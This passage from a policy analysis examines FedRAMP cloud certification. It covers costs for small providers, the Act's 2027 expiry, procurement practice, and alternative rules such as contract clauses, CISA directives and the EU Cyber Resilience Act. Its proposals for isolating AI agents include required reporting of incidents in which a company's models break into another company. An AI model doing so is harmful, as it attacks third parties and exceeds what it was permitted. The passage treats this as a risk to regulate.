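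Supporters of 20x argue that automation will reduce the cost. Once a provider has written a check, it can run it thousands of times for almost nothing, while under Rev5 somebody had to gather screenshots and rewrite documents for each assessment. OpenAI wrote that it did not have to choose "between speed and rigor". However, A-LIGN's *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules* answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether automation makes certification easier. A-LIGN sells assessments, so it benefits if the work stays difficult. But FedRAMP itself acknowledged in its preview of the 2026 rules that hundreds of new rules would make independent assessments much broader, though it expected most of the added checks to be quick.

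Automation probably lowers the cost of staying certified, but it helps large companies more, because much of the expense is in building the checks. Suppose certification costs $1 million at the start and $300,000 a year afterward, or an average of $500,000 a year over five years. A company with $100 million in annual federal sales would spend 0.5% of those sales on it, and a company with $2 million would spend 25%. If automation cut the total in half, the small company would still spend 12.5%.

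Stricter rules could therefore leave agencies with fewer, larger suppliers. This has not happened yet, but the program's recent growth came before the new vulnerability rules became mandatory. An early sign would be small providers giving up their certifications in the first half of 2027.

FedRAMP offers small companies Class A, which lets a provider reuse a private-sector audit it already has but sets weaker security requirements. Under the July rules, a Class A provider had to address only seven of the Key Security Indicators. These included restricting network traffic and logging changes, but not the two indicators on least privilege, which would do the most to limit a hijacked agent. FedRAMP announced updates to the Class A rules on December 3. It has also proposed ending Li-SaaS, an older route for low-risk software. That would leave small companies more dependent on Class A.

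A small company can also run its product inside another company's certified environment. Palantir, for example, sells this through its FedStart program. The small company avoids building and certifying everything itself. But many services then rely on the same few hosts, so an attacker who broke into one could threaten dozens of products.

### Will the program last?

The FedRAMP Authorization Act expires on December 23, 2027, five years after it became law, and Congress has not yet renewed it. If the act lapses, FedRAMP could continue, as it did for 11 years before the act passed. But the program would lose its strongest legal support, including agencies' duty to presume that an existing assessment is adequate. An agency could then more easily demand its own review, and a provider would have less to gain from certification.

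FedRAMP's plans assume that it will continue. FedRAMP says existing Rev5 certifications are due to outlast the Act by at least a year, "unless FedRAMP is otherwise directed". Congress passed the original law as part of the annual defense authorization act and could renew it the same way. The expiry date also gives Congress a chance to improve the law, for example by setting a minimum standard for logs or requiring FedRAMP to publish its enforcement record.

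The program also depends on a few people. In July 2026, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wrote on LinkedIn that his office needed experienced technologists but that federal hiring was "terribly broken". He also called the preference for veterans unfair when it stops agencies from considering anyone else. GSA put him on leave on July 31, and its administrator, Ed Forst, said the agency would not tolerate disrespect toward veterans. Waterman returned in late August, and GSA did not comment on why (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*).

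Nothing in the public record connects the FedRAMP director's leave to his criticism of slow vendors a week earlier. His office continued its routine work without him, opening a request for comment on August 6 and starting to grant Class A certifications that month. A longer absence could have done more harm, because someone senior has to back a threat to revoke a large company's certification. The dispute did not resolve his complaint. FedRAMP still needs skilled reviewers, and he now has a reason to be careful about how he asks for them.

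Agencies can also weaken certification by how they buy cloud services. In a July 28 memo, the Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff not to state or imply in contract documents that a cloud vendor must already have a certification to compete. Edwards reported that vendors submit their security documents after they win. Zack Schwartz, who signed the memo, wanted to avoid delays in buying critical systems.

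The memo is compatible with OMB's policy, which generally protects competition, and it does not excuse anyone from the security review. It also helps small companies, which can wait to spend money on certification until they have a customer. But the department will now often review a product after choosing it, when a rejection means starting the purchase again. GSA is stricter in OneGov, its program for negotiating discounts, where vendors have to get certified to take part, according to Nextgov/FCW. Even there, certification has not always come first, since OpenAI made its $1 offer to agencies in August 2025, five months before ChatGPT was certified.

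### Other ways to impose the same rules

Patching deadlines, agent isolation and better logs do not have to come from FedRAMP. Three other legal tools could require them, and each would reach systems that certification misses:

| Tool | Who has to comply | Gap it could fill | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contract clause | Companies that accept the contract | A supplier's research systems, and software installed on agencies' machines | No effect on companies without federal contracts |
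| CISA directive | Federal civilian agencies | Systems that agencies run themselves | CISA cannot use it to order a company to act |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Products from companies with no government customers | Mostly does not cover standalone cloud services |

A contract clause is the most flexible of these because it doesn't have to follow FedRAMP's definition of scope. An agency could require an AI company to isolate its research agents, or to report any incident in which its models break into another company, even if no federal data is at risk. GSA already assesses the security of some contractors' own systems in a five-phase process. According to Mondaq, GSA first decides whether the contractor should follow FedRAMP's requirements or those in NIST's SP 800-171, and a later phase includes an independent assessment.

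Government-wide contract clauses take much longer. After Russian hackers got into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, President Biden ordered new cybersecurity clauses in May 2021. The council that writes federal contract rules did not publish its proposals until October 2023. A single agency can move faster, but if each agency writes its own clause, providers will face the conflicting demands that FedRAMP was supposed to end.

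CISA's directives are the fastest tool. The June 2026 directive gave agencies six months to start meeting its patching deadlines and led FedRAMP to bring its own deadlines forward by about six months. A similar directive on AI agents could require agencies to keep a list of the agents they use, limit what those agents can do and log their actions. It would cover agents that agencies run on their own machines, including installed programs like Codex. FedRAMP would then have a strong reason to write matching rules for providers, as it did for vulnerabilities. The military and intelligence agencies would need their own version, since CISA's directives do not apply to them.

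The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, has by far the widest reach. It applies to nearly all hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, whoever the customers are. Makers have to fix security flaws for a support period of normally at least five years. When they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, they have 24 hours to report it. The reporting duty starts on September 11, 2026, and most other duties start on December 11, 2027, less than two weeks before the FedRAMP Authorization Act expires. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

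American customers would benefit too, because a company that fixes a flaw for its European customers will usually send everyone the same update. The law would apply to network devices like F5's, which FedRAMP cannot regulate. The law also covers online services that a product needs to work, such as the server behind a phone app, but most standalone cloud services fall under other EU rules.

The Act is less precise than FedRAMP about the three defenses. It requires makers to fix flaws "without delay" but sets no deadline in days. Its requirements to limit the ways attackers can get in and to record security-related activity are general, with nothing specific to AI agents. Makers can also assess many ordinary products themselves. An American law could combine the Act's reach with fixed deadlines, but Congress would have to pass it. In the meantime, CISA could issue a directive on agents, and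 agencies could add clauses on research systems to their next contracts with AI companies.
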